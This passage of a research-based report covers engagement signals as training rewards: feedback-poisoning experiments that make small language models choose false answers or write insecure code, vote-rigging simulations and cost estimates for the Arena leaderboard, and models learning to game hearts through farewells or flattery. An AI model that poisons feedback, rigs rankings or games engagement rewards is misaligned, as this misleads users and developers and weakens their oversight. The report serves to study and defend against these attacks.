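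Hillel and colleagues used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, and reported their main results for Zephyr. The usual training set had 2,000 rated examples, of which the attacker supplied 200. A public dataset represented honest users. After training, the researchers asked the model plain questions, as any other user might.

Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one in 5% of two-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

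The effect also persisted when 100 poisoned examples about financial news were mixed with 10,000 honest ones. The model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest feedback did not counteract the poisoned examples because it was mostly about unrelated matters. If so, the attacker supplied only 1% of the data but nearly all the data on that subject. An attack on a subject that thousands of users ask about and rate honestly would probably need many more poisoned ratings.

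The attack was weaker than the results from two-choice questions suggest. When the model had to answer in its own words, it mostly ignored the false claims about the animal and the news, even when 40% of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated false claims in 16% of answers. Having to work through prompts and ratings seriously limited the attack. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model gave them in 93% of open-ended answers.

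Code was the exception. With the usual 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the programs the model wrote in the open-ended test contained the security flaw the attacker had approved. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overturn something it knows. The result for code is more worrying in practice, because insecure code can still work, so a programmer may have no reason to complain about it.

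The effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments trained the model directly on approval or disapproval of single answers, without a separate reward model. With another common method, which trains on pairs of answers, the effect was about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. These figures are far below 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

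These experiments differed considerably from commercial training. The models were small, a dataset stood in for the honest users, and nobody filtered the ratings or weighed them against other rewards. Hillel and colleagues also tested whether prompts could get GPT-5 to produce the false answers, and the prompts worked 43% of the time, but they did not train the model. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. However, a large training set may offer less protection than one would expect. They cite Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

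### Rigging a leaderboard

Votes on public leaderboards are also user feedback, and researchers have measured more precisely how many false votes it takes to change the rankings. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user asks a question, two models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. The site turns these votes into scores with the same formula that developers use to train reward models on pairs of answers. A high rank is good advertising, so a model's developer has a motive to cheat.

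To cheat, a voter has to recognise the target model from its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that a simple word-counting program could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most models. In their simulated attack, which used 1.7 million past votes, it took 696 false votes to lift the second-ranked model to first and 3,127 to lift the fifth to first. Models with fewer honest votes were easier to move. The 129th-ranked model needed only 381 false votes to rise four places.

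The attacker would have to start many more conversations than these figures suggest, because most conversations would not include the target. Casting the 696 votes took about 45,000 conversations.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a target model's ranking by voting in conversations where it does not appear, because the models' scores depend on one another. If the target has often beaten model A, a false vote for A over model B raises the target's score as well as A's, since the target's past wins were against a model that is now rated higher. In an idealised simulation, 20,000 rigged votes that included these conversations lifted a model by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only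 about one place. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess which models had written the answers, the average gain was three to five places.

An attacker who knows exactly which votes matter can change the leader with far fewer votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that adding nine votes to a set of 57,477 Arena votes, or reversing three, put a different model on top. An outsider can add votes but can't reverse other people's. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes could change the leader, depending on how close the scores were.

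These results partly reflect near-ties. A few votes will reverse two models that are almost level, but their order meant little to begin with. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the overtaking model to lead by more than the statistical uncertainty, it took about 13 times as many changes on average. Some rankings also withstood added votes. On MT-Bench, whose votes came from experts, adding votes equal to 5% of the total did not change the leader.

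*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) describes the same risk to leaderboards for image generators, because attackers can recognise these models, like chatbots, by their output.

### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues worked out the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × c + d

Here *N* is the number of actions, *m* is how many the site allows per account, *a* is the price of an account, *c* is the price of an action, and *d* is the one-off cost of building the program that recognises the target. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Arena had defences at the time, but on a site with none, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attack costs little more than *d*, estimated at $440.

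Fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past the text-message check that many sites require. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. Attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another.

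If Arena required a text-message check and allowed 100 conversations per account, the attack's 45,000 conversations would need 450 accounts, costing $117 at $0.26 each. Limits on accounts alone would therefore hardly deter anyone. If the site also rejected repeated questions, the attacker would need a new question each time and a new program to recognise the target's answer to it. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per question, or $99,000 for the whole attack.

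A model's own developer has the most to gain from rigging user feedback and would pay less to do it, because it can keep a record of everything its model writes and look for matches, or train the model to give recognisable answers to certain questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that Arena told developers when testing of their models would begin and under what alias, which may have made manipulation easier.

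The attack has probably become harder since these simulations, which used votes up to January 2025, and the reward for cheating has probably grown too. Arena now says it attracts tens of millions of visitors a month, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). If many of them vote, an attacker would need more false votes to change an established model's ranking.

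### Fake engagement on social networks

Social networks use recommender systems, programs that choose what to show each person based partly on what other people have liked, shared or watched. Sellers offer fake reactions in bulk. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts spent €252 on fake engagement for 126 posts on seven networks. They received about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from 30,011 accounts, at roughly a quarter of a euro cent each.

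Most of the fake engagement lasted long enough to influence a system that learns from recent data. After four weeks, 43% of it was still visible on X, 56% on YouTube, 84% on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of their engagement remained. A developer who collected likes there without checking whether the accounts still existed would have trained on most of the fake ones. Even prompt removal may come too late for a system like Cursor's coding assistant, which can learn from users' responses within hours.

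Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured how much fake engagement cost and how long it lasted, but not whether it led the networks to show the posts to more people. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (2020) suggests why it might. It shows mathematically that fake users can mislead common methods of learning which products to display, so that unpopular products take the most visible places. This can be hard to undo because real customers see less of the products pushed down the page and have fewer chances to show that they like them. The paper also offers algorithms that eventually find the best ranking despite the fake users.

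A temporary burst of behaviour can have lasting effects on a live recommender system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after it ended. This suggests that a burst of fake engagement could keep affecting a recommender after the spending on it stopped, if the system counted it as real. The engagement in the experiment was real, so the result is not evidence that fake engagement would get past the filters.

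Platforms may also have a reason to leave false signals in place. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses users who coordinate to give untruthful ratings as a protest against an algorithm. In its model, these ratings can leave a platform that values total engagement better off than honest ones would. An AI developer that measures success mainly by engagement could have the same incentive.

### How much influence a false signal buys

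The table compares the number of false signals with their effect in the studies that measured both.

| Target | False signals | Share of all signals | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, two-choice questions about financial news | 100 ratings | 1% | Chose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% |
| Small language model, open-ended questions | 5,000 ratings | 50% | Gave false answers 16% of the time |
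| Arena, second-ranked model | 696 votes | 0.04% | Rose to first place |
| Arena, lower-ranked models | 20,000 votes | About 1% | Rose about ten places |
| Arena, smaller set of votes | 9 votes | 0.02% | A different model came first |

Manipulating a leaderboard takes a much smaller share of the feedback than manipulating a language model, but swapping two nearly equal models in a ranking is also a much smaller change than making a model give false answers about a subject. The voters in these simulations also knew which comparisons to influence, and untargeted votes achieve far less. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that it took 10% adversarial or low-quality votes to shift a model by up to five places.

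False signals seem to have the most influence where there are few honest ones, such as on an obscure subject or for a model with few votes. The organisers of ramp-and-dump schemes choose small companies for much the same reason. A developer that found only 1% of all its ratings suspicious would therefore learn little unless it also knew whether those ratings were concentrated on a few subjects.

Researchers have documented fake engagement on live social networks, but in the studies described here they poisoned language models' feedback only in the laboratory. The leaderboard attacks were also simulations, run on past votes to avoid disturbing the real rankings. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because each of a careful attacker's ratings would look ordinary, and a developer that discovered an attack might not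 publicise it.

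## Which parts of the investor pattern carry over to model training

Fake votes and ratings could distort a reward whether or not chatbot users resemble small investors. The comparison matters for sincere reactions, though some parts of it hold up better than others. Users who react to an answer are like investors who buy a stock, while the model under training is closer to a company or promoter that keeps changing what it offers until more people respond.

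### Noticing comes before judging

In Barber and Odean's account, investors consider only the few stocks that catch their attention, then choose among them according to their preferences. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, found a similar two-step process on an experimental music site, where visitors chose a song to sample and then decided whether to download it. Among visitors who saw no information about other people's choices, the appeal of a song's title was almost unrelated to whether listeners liked the song. Title appeal explained only about 1% of the variation in how often they went on to download it.

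A positive reaction to a chatbot's answer also depends on two chances:

P(positive reaction) = P(user reacts) × P(reaction is positive, given that the user reacts)

Suppose 1% of users react to response A and 80% of those reactions are positive, while 3% of users react to response B and 40% of those reactions are positive.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who react | 1% | 3% |
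| Users who react positively | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Users who react negatively | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Positive minus negative | +0.6% | −0.6% |

A reward that counts only positive reactions favours B, although most people who reacted to B disliked it. A reward that subtracts negative reactions from positive ones favours A. A reward that counts every reaction, regardless of sentiment, favours B by three to one. Similarly, French investors traded more when people posted more, whether or not the posts were positive.

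The steps come in a different order in a private chat. An investor has to notice a stock before judging it, but a chatbot user already has the answer on the screen and usually reads it before deciding whether to react. Attention therefore affects whether users record an opinion more than whether they form one. The search problem doesn't carry over to a private chat, but it returns when people scroll through a public feed, and the multiplication applies in both settings.

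### Missing complaints and scarce short sellers

B wins when only positive reactions are counted, because its many critics don't affect the score. Small investors rarely sell short, which has a similar effect, since a pessimist who owns no shares in a company usually can't sell any. A reward based only on hearts, such as the one Han and colleagues used, is more one-sided than the stock market, where pessimists who already own shares can sell them.

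Complaints don't have to count for much to reverse the result. If each negative reaction subtracts *w* times what a positive one adds, the scores are

A = 0.8 − 0.2w

B = 1.2 − 1.8w

A wins when *w* is above 0.25. Cursor's simplified reward for code suggestions subtracts a third as much for a rejection as it adds for an acceptance, which would be enough for A to win here.

A complaint button may not help much if few people press it. Suppose complaining takes more effort than praising, so only a fifth of the 1.8% who dislike B and of the 0.2% who dislike A do it. Even if each complaint cancels one positive reaction, B still wins with 0.84% net positive reactions to A's 0.76%. Reddit has a downvote button, but Glenski and Weninger (2016) note in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the vast majority of votes there are upvotes and that the site discourages downvoting except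 for things like spam.

Counting negative reactions also introduces errors. Subtracting annoyed users' complaints would further lower the scores of justified refusals, which already get few hearts. This part of the comparison closely fits a reward based only on hearts. It fits less well when users complain as readily as they praise and the developer counts both.

### Whether people copy each other's reactions

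Some small investors imitate one another, at least in what they write. In *Reddit's self-organised bull runs*, Semenova and Winkler (2021) studied WallStreetBets posts from 2012 to mid-2020, before the GameStop episode. They followed users who posted about the same stock several times and interacted with other users between those posts, and used statistical methods meant to separate peer influence from shared news. When users updated their outlook on a stock, their own earlier view had a weight of 0.16 and their peers' views 0.11.

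Users of a private chat don't see each other's reactions, so users copying one another can't explain the farewells that Meta's assistant learned. Many people must have responded warmly to the same phrases independently.

Public posts do show other people's reactions. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how this affects voting on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments one fake upvote, one fake downvote, or no extra vote. The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. According to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments with a fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes that the net effect was not significant.

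*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, *Science*, 2013) explains that the fake votes drew attention to the comments and led more people to vote. They also changed opinions, since similar groups of users gave a higher proportion of upvotes to comments with a fake upvote. In the formula above, a fake upvote raised both the chance of a reaction and the chance that it was positive.

MIT News reported that positive herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. It also quoted outside researchers Duncan Watts, who asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site, and Matthew Jackson, who asked why people herd on some topics and not others.

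Glenski and Weninger partly answered Watts's question with experiments on Reddit. They randomly gave each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later.

| Where the fake vote appeared | How the site sorted items | Effect of one upvote on the final score | Effect of one downvote on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | By time | +25% | No significant change |
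| Posts on Reddit | By score and other rankings | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | By votes, among replies to the same item | No significant gain | −37% |

So users don't always correct unfair downvotes. These averages are uncertain because a few very popular items dominate them, while most posts end with a score of 2 or less. The Reddit results also can't show whether people imitated the first vote or the post was just seen more, since an upvote moves a post up the page, where more people see it, and most voters upvote. Glenski and Weninger think this added visibility accounts for most of the gain for posts. The news site sorted comments by time, so its result is better evidence that people were responding to the vote itself.

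A very small group may set these scores on Reddit. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that 0.25% of daily visitors vote on the items they view. That is not far from the 0.1% of messages that got a heart at Meta, but a Reddit vote also affects what the other 99.75% of visitors see.

### The music experiment and its critics

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the best-known experiment on popularity, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started from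 zero.

Running eight worlds in parallel shows how much of a song's success is luck, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Nobody can observe this in a real market, which has only one history. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Popularity counts also made success less equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets nearly all of them. When the songs appeared in a grid in random order, showing the counts raised the coefficient from about 0.25 to 0.35. The coefficient was 0.20 for a randomly ordered list without counts and 0.51 for a list that showed counts and put the most downloaded songs at the top.

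Krumme and colleagues argued that the counts affected only which songs people sampled, not which of the sampled songs they downloaded. If so, popularity works the way attention does in the investor research. Part of their argument is weak because the lack of a link between appeal and downloads comes from participants who saw no counts. Their simulation is better evidence, because popularity influenced only which songs were sampled, yet the resulting inequality was close to that in the real experiment. Muchnik and colleagues found that votes on comments changed opinions too, so the conclusion may not extend to pressing a like button.

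Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, disputes the idea that popular mistakes last. A worse option A can keep its lead over a better one only if

P(next person chooses A) ≥ A's share of the choices so far

Suppose only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group chose it. If the rate at which later people choose A is halfway between 15% and A's share of all choices so far, 55% of the second group choose it. With groups of equal size, A's overall share falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose it, and the share keeps falling. People imitate the crowd throughout, but not strongly enough to preserve the first group's skewed result.

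Van de Rijt found this pattern in several earlier experiments, including a follow-up by Salganik and Watts, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. Partway through, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But in all 20 pairs where the reversal had favoured the worse song, the better song regained ground. Both findings can hold because a false count can increase a song's downloads without increasing them enough to sustain its lead. In van de Rijt's own experiment, which ran for longer, the better option overtook the artificially popular one in every trial.

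This is a serious objection to assuming that imitation makes public likes useless. However, van de Rijt's argument applies where people can reach unpopular options as easily as popular ones, and many feeds are built to make popular options easier to reach. The music data suggest how much this difference matters. In the second half of the experiment that showed songs in a random grid, the correlation between a song's popularity and its quality was between 0.73 and 0.81 in the eight worlds, about the same as the 0.79 expected without any influence. When songs were listed by popularity, the correlation was between 0.46 and 0.74, compared with an expected 0.75.

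Showing popularity can even help if the site orders items well. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* proves, for a model of the music experiment, that showing download counts increases expected downloads when the site ranks songs for performance instead of simply by past popularity. Imitation is absent from private chats, and its effect in public feeds depends on how the platform sorts posts and when the developer collects the reactions. A system trained on the first few hours of likes would learn early readers' mistakes before later readers could correct them.

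### Training looks for what attracts attention

Small investors respond to what catches their attention, but they don't experiment to find out what catches other people's. Training comes close to such an experiment because it reinforces whichever answers score highest, so a slight bias that all users share can have a large effect.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers end with a warm farewell, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a farewell by 1.2 because farewells get slightly more hearts. After 25 rounds, 49% of answers end with one, and after 50 rounds, 99% do. This happens even though users don't copy one another or grow fonder of farewells. Penalties and competing rewards can slow or stop this growth, but Bhaskar and colleagues' bonus for the word "absolutely" shows how fast it can be.

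Companies and promoters also look for ways to attract attention, but a company can only occasionally announce something like a takeover, while a model can easily put the same sentence in every answer. This is the largest difference between the two settings, and it makes training more exploitable than the investor evidence alone would suggest. It is also why a reward model's score can keep rising after the answers start to get worse, which has no close parallel among investors who are simply buying.

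People who create things for an audience show a milder version of the same behaviour. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,008 participants to choose one of up to 12 small black-and-white images, change 1 to 24 of its pixels, and add the result to the collection. The participants' goal was to make an image that later participants would choose. The researchers ran 128 separate collections for 60 rounds each, and in half of them participants could see how often earlier people had chosen each image.

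Participants who saw these counts made more cautious changes. The odds that they turned an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and the odds that they extended a feature it already had were 18% higher. The collections became less varied, and success became more unequal (a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61). For most of the experiment, other people rated their images as less attractive and less creative. The gap narrowed or possibly reversed in the last 12 rounds, perhaps because small changes are less likely to spoil an image that is already good.

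In this experiment, choices based on popularity mostly replaced random ones, while choices based on the images themselves stayed about as common. People kept using their own judgement, which limited how far they chased popularity. When a developer trains a model on popularity, any limit has to come from other rewards or from a penalty for changing the model too much.

### What corrects a mistake

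When attention pushes up a share price, the higher price discourages new buyers and gives owners a reason to sell. Barber and Odean cite an early version of the Shanghai study in which prices returned to their earlier level within ten trading days, even without short sellers.

Unlike a stock, a reward has no price that rises with demand. The thousandth farewell gets the same predicted score as the first unless the developer updates the reward model. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model works somewhat like a price, but the developer sets its rate, and that rate doesn't rise when somebody spots a mistake.

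A/B tests can partly fill the role of short sellers, because they measure what real users do and can reveal that a reward model has predicted reactions badly. But short sellers profit when the crowd is wrong, whereas an A/B test that counts hearts favours whichever version the crowd likes most. In Han and colleagues' test, the version with visible reward hacking received the most hearts.

Retraining the reward model on new reactions has the same limitation. A new reward model can learn that people have tired of constant farewells once they stop leaving hearts on them, but it will learn to reward flattery again if people still enjoy it. Slower signals, such as whether a user is still active weeks later, might reveal the problem, but Han and colleagues warn that these are much harder to predict from individual answers. A developer might therefore notice the harm in a long test without being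 able to tell which answers caused it.

The correction of errors carries over least well to model training. Market prices can stay too high for weeks, but many people have a financial reason to look for such errors. With an engagement reward, usually only the developer can correct the error, and the developer may be judging success by the same engagement.

### How strong the comparison is

Robinhood's list of top movers best supports the comparison because it changed what people bought without any deception. The farewells at Meta similarly arose from sincere reactions, and neither case involved fake accounts. The investor research also has evidence that research on chatbots mostly lacks, including years of records of what people did with their own money and a natural experiment that separated the effect of displaying a stock from the stock's merits.

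A sceptic could reply that the surviving parts of the comparison don't need evidence about investors. Chatbot users don't lose money on a misplaced heart, and neither the search problem nor imitation applies in a private chat. The remaining points are that some features prompt more reactions than others and that a one-sided count will favour them, which Meta's experiments show directly. The investor figures also can't predict how many extra hearts a cheerful answer will get, and even among investors, attention explains only part of what people buy.

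The sceptic is right about private chats and the size of the effects. The objection is weaker for models that learn from public feeds, where people choose among many items, see each other's reactions, and notice what a ranking puts in front of them. Developers have published much less about training on those reactions, so evidence from investors, songs and comments is more useful there.

### Whether language models follow crowds themselves

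A model can learn to exploit human attention without following crowds. Crowd-following can also occur in models that were not trained on likes, and researchers have studied it separately, mainly because investors have started to use language models for trading.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an earlier laboratory experiment with four language models in place of 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models traded on their hint, which the paper calls rational, in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored the hint because of earlier trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the crowd.

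The models did not always trade better, because they gave too little weight to other people's trades, which can contain useful information. After Hansen and Lee added instructions on how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often when doing so was profitable, though they still showed some bias against it. Their behaviour was also sensitive to superficial details, and they made very few rational decisions when good news was labelled "red" and bad news "green". The models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are well behind those available in late 2026.

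*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with live prices and simulated money. In October 2026, 200 trading agents from four model families started with $100,000 each and traded for seven trading days. The agents worked in groups of ten. Some groups could communicate through message boards or shared notes, and others were isolated.

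In two of the four model families, agents that communicated held more of the same stocks. Excluding a fund that tracks the American market, two isolated DeepSeek agents had on average 14% of their money in the same investments, compared with 30% to 40% for two that could communicate. But isolated agents also made the same choices. All 50 agents based on Claude Opus bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, and five of the isolated ones bought at the same price in the same second. Someone who saw only the trades could easily have mistaken this for copying.

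Fayaz and colleagues used the order in which the agents started each morning to separate copying from shared habits and news. This order was unrelated to the agents' earlier results or activity. An agent could read another's new post only if it started late enough, so two that started together could not read each other's. Seeing a post made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of eight or more words from it. The estimated effect on that morning's trades was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 9.3, so there may have been no effect. Influence over several days is more plausible, since some trading rules took one to four days to spread through a group. Each combination of model and communication method had only one group, so differences between groups could be partly due to chance.

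Similar models may make a market less stable even if they don't copy each other. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), adding language models generally moved prices closer to the true value. That benefit disappeared when the models relied on the same information, and misleading information could leave the market less stable than one with only uninformed traders. More capable models were also more alike in failing to correct errors. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) concludes that the evidence on herding is mixed, since one study found that models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their instructions. It also concludes that nobody has yet tested whether herding dominates in live markets.

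## Ways to make engagement rewards harder to exploit

Engagement rewards can fail because some answers prompt more reactions than others of equal merit, because people react to things they don't value, because training pushes a model towards answers its reward model can't score accurately, or because outsiders fake reactions. These faults need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. A model or an attacker may also learn to meet a remedy's requirements without improving the answers.

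### Correcting for uneven notice

If a developer knows how likely a satisfied user is to react, it can allow for the satisfied users who stay silent. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each reaction by the chance of observing it:

estimated share who like the answer = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ / pᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of views, *hᵢ* is 1 if view *i* led to a heart and 0 if it didn't, and *pᵢ* is the chance that a user who liked the answer would leave a heart. If that chance is one in a thousand, each heart counts as a thousand satisfied users.

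In the earlier example, a tax explanation got 9 hearts per 10,000 views and a farewell that satisfied fewer users got 20, because satisfied users left a heart 0.1% of the time on the explanation and 0.4% of the time on the farewell. Dividing the hearts by these rates gives 9,000 satisfied users for the explanation and 5,000 for the farewell, which ranks the two correctly.

The cost is high variance, because a few hearts now decide everything. If *θ* is the true share of users who like an answer, the typical chance error in the estimate is

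√((θ/p − θ²) / N)

That is 30 percentage points for the explanation and 11 for the farewell. The farewell would still rank first by chance about 9% of the time. Cutting the explanation's error to 3 points would take a million views. Developers can reduce the variance by capping the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 500 per heart, the explanation's estimate falls to 4,500 and the farewell ranks first again.

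The method also needs the right probabilities. Nobody records the users who liked an answer but did nothing, so a developer has to estimate how many there were. Krishnan and Evans didn't have the probabilities, so they adjusted for each author's usual engagement instead.

A model can exploit errors in these estimates. If the developer assumed a 0.1% chance for every answer, the farewell's 20 hearts would imply 20,000 satisfied users from only 10,000 views. Training would then favour anything that prompted more hearts than the developer expected. Attackers benefit too, because a planted heart counts most on subjects where honest users rarely react, and those subjects were already the easiest to attack.

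A developer can avoid much of this by choosing which users to survey. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It points out that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, whereas a survey about a particular post usually goes to a random sample. The platform sets the chance of being surveyed, so it doesn't have to estimate it, but the people who answer may still differ from those who don't.

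Random surveys also make false feedback harder to supply. In the earlier example, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages alongside a million honest ones supplied half of all the hearts. If the developer instead surveyed users about a random 0.1% of messages, the attacker would receive about one survey and honest users about 1,000. Even if only 5% of honest users replied, the attacker would supply about 2% of the answers.

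### Asking people what they want

Surveys can also show where people's reactions differ from what they value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

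Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. Among political tweets, they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 lower. The engagement-ranked tweets were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards political opponents (by 0.24), and users felt worse about their opponents after reading them. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. A developer who looked only at time spent would have missed how little people preferred the tweets.

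Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter chose.

It also had a drawback, because the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People apparently chose to filter out criticism of their own side more than hostility in general. A chatbot trained on similar surveys might learn to agree with each user's politics, as Williams and colleagues' model did from thumbs-up ratings.

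The version published in 2025 describes a partial fix, which breaks ties between equally rated tweets by favoring those that don't express hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. But the researchers had to decide that hostility was bad, since users' preferences alone did not remove it.

These results come from one point in time and a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform that could choose among thousands of tweets might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

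Surveys are hard to use in training because there are so few answers. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used surveys about individual posts, typically training a model to predict the answers of everyone they didn't ask. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation, leaving plenty of error for a model trained on them to exploit. If people rate flattery highly in surveys, even perfect predictions of their answers would reward it.

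### Choosing better reactions and waiting longer

Some reactions reflect what people value better than others. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American users' stated values, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

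People generally liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies did not follow this pattern. Among Democrats, the correlation with matching values was 0.25 for likes, 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. Among Republicans, it was only 0.06 for replies. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that the ranking then shows them more posts to argue with. Replies made up 6.8% of reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

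This explanation is plausible but needs a causal test. The data on individual reactions came from just 149 people over 24 hours, and in a replication the ranking's correlation with Republicans' values was slightly positive. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of any reward that counts replies as approval, as Krishnan and Evans's formula does.

Giving replies less weight could remove a useful signal of whether users will keep coming back. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally found that reactions requiring more effort, such as long comments, predicted this better. In 2021, Facebook nevertheless stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Training a model on likes and reposts alone would reward it less for starting arguments, but it could still learn to attract likes with farewells.

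Another approach is to wait and see whether people stay. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which early and late results pointed in opposite directions:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.
- Facebook removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. They were more active after a month and less active after two years.

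Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, and a test that short would have favoured the wrong version in both cases. Longer tests are expensive, and a developer that releases a new model every few weeks can't wait two years to judge each one. Working out which reactions best predict retention is also hard, because experiments can cover only a few combinations of weights, and ordinary usage data mixes the effect of the posts with differences between users.

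Superficial tricks are less likely to raise retention than hearts, since people can tire of a phrase within weeks. But a model could still bring people back by making them dependent on it or leaving tasks unfinished. Attackers could also fake retention, though they would have to keep fake accounts active for weeks.

### Limiting how hard training pushes

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to give engagement a small weight. At Meta, cutting the weight on predicted hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 preserved more helpfulness but lost about two-thirds of the gain in hearts, and it didn't stop the extra farewells. A low weight slows exploitation but doesn't change which behaviours are rewarded. Any fixed weight also lets a model trade helpfulness for hearts whenever that raises its total reward.

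A hard constraint sets a floor instead. The developer asks for as much engagement as possible while average helpfulness stays above a chosen level. In training, this can take the form

score = engagement + μ × (helpfulness − floor)

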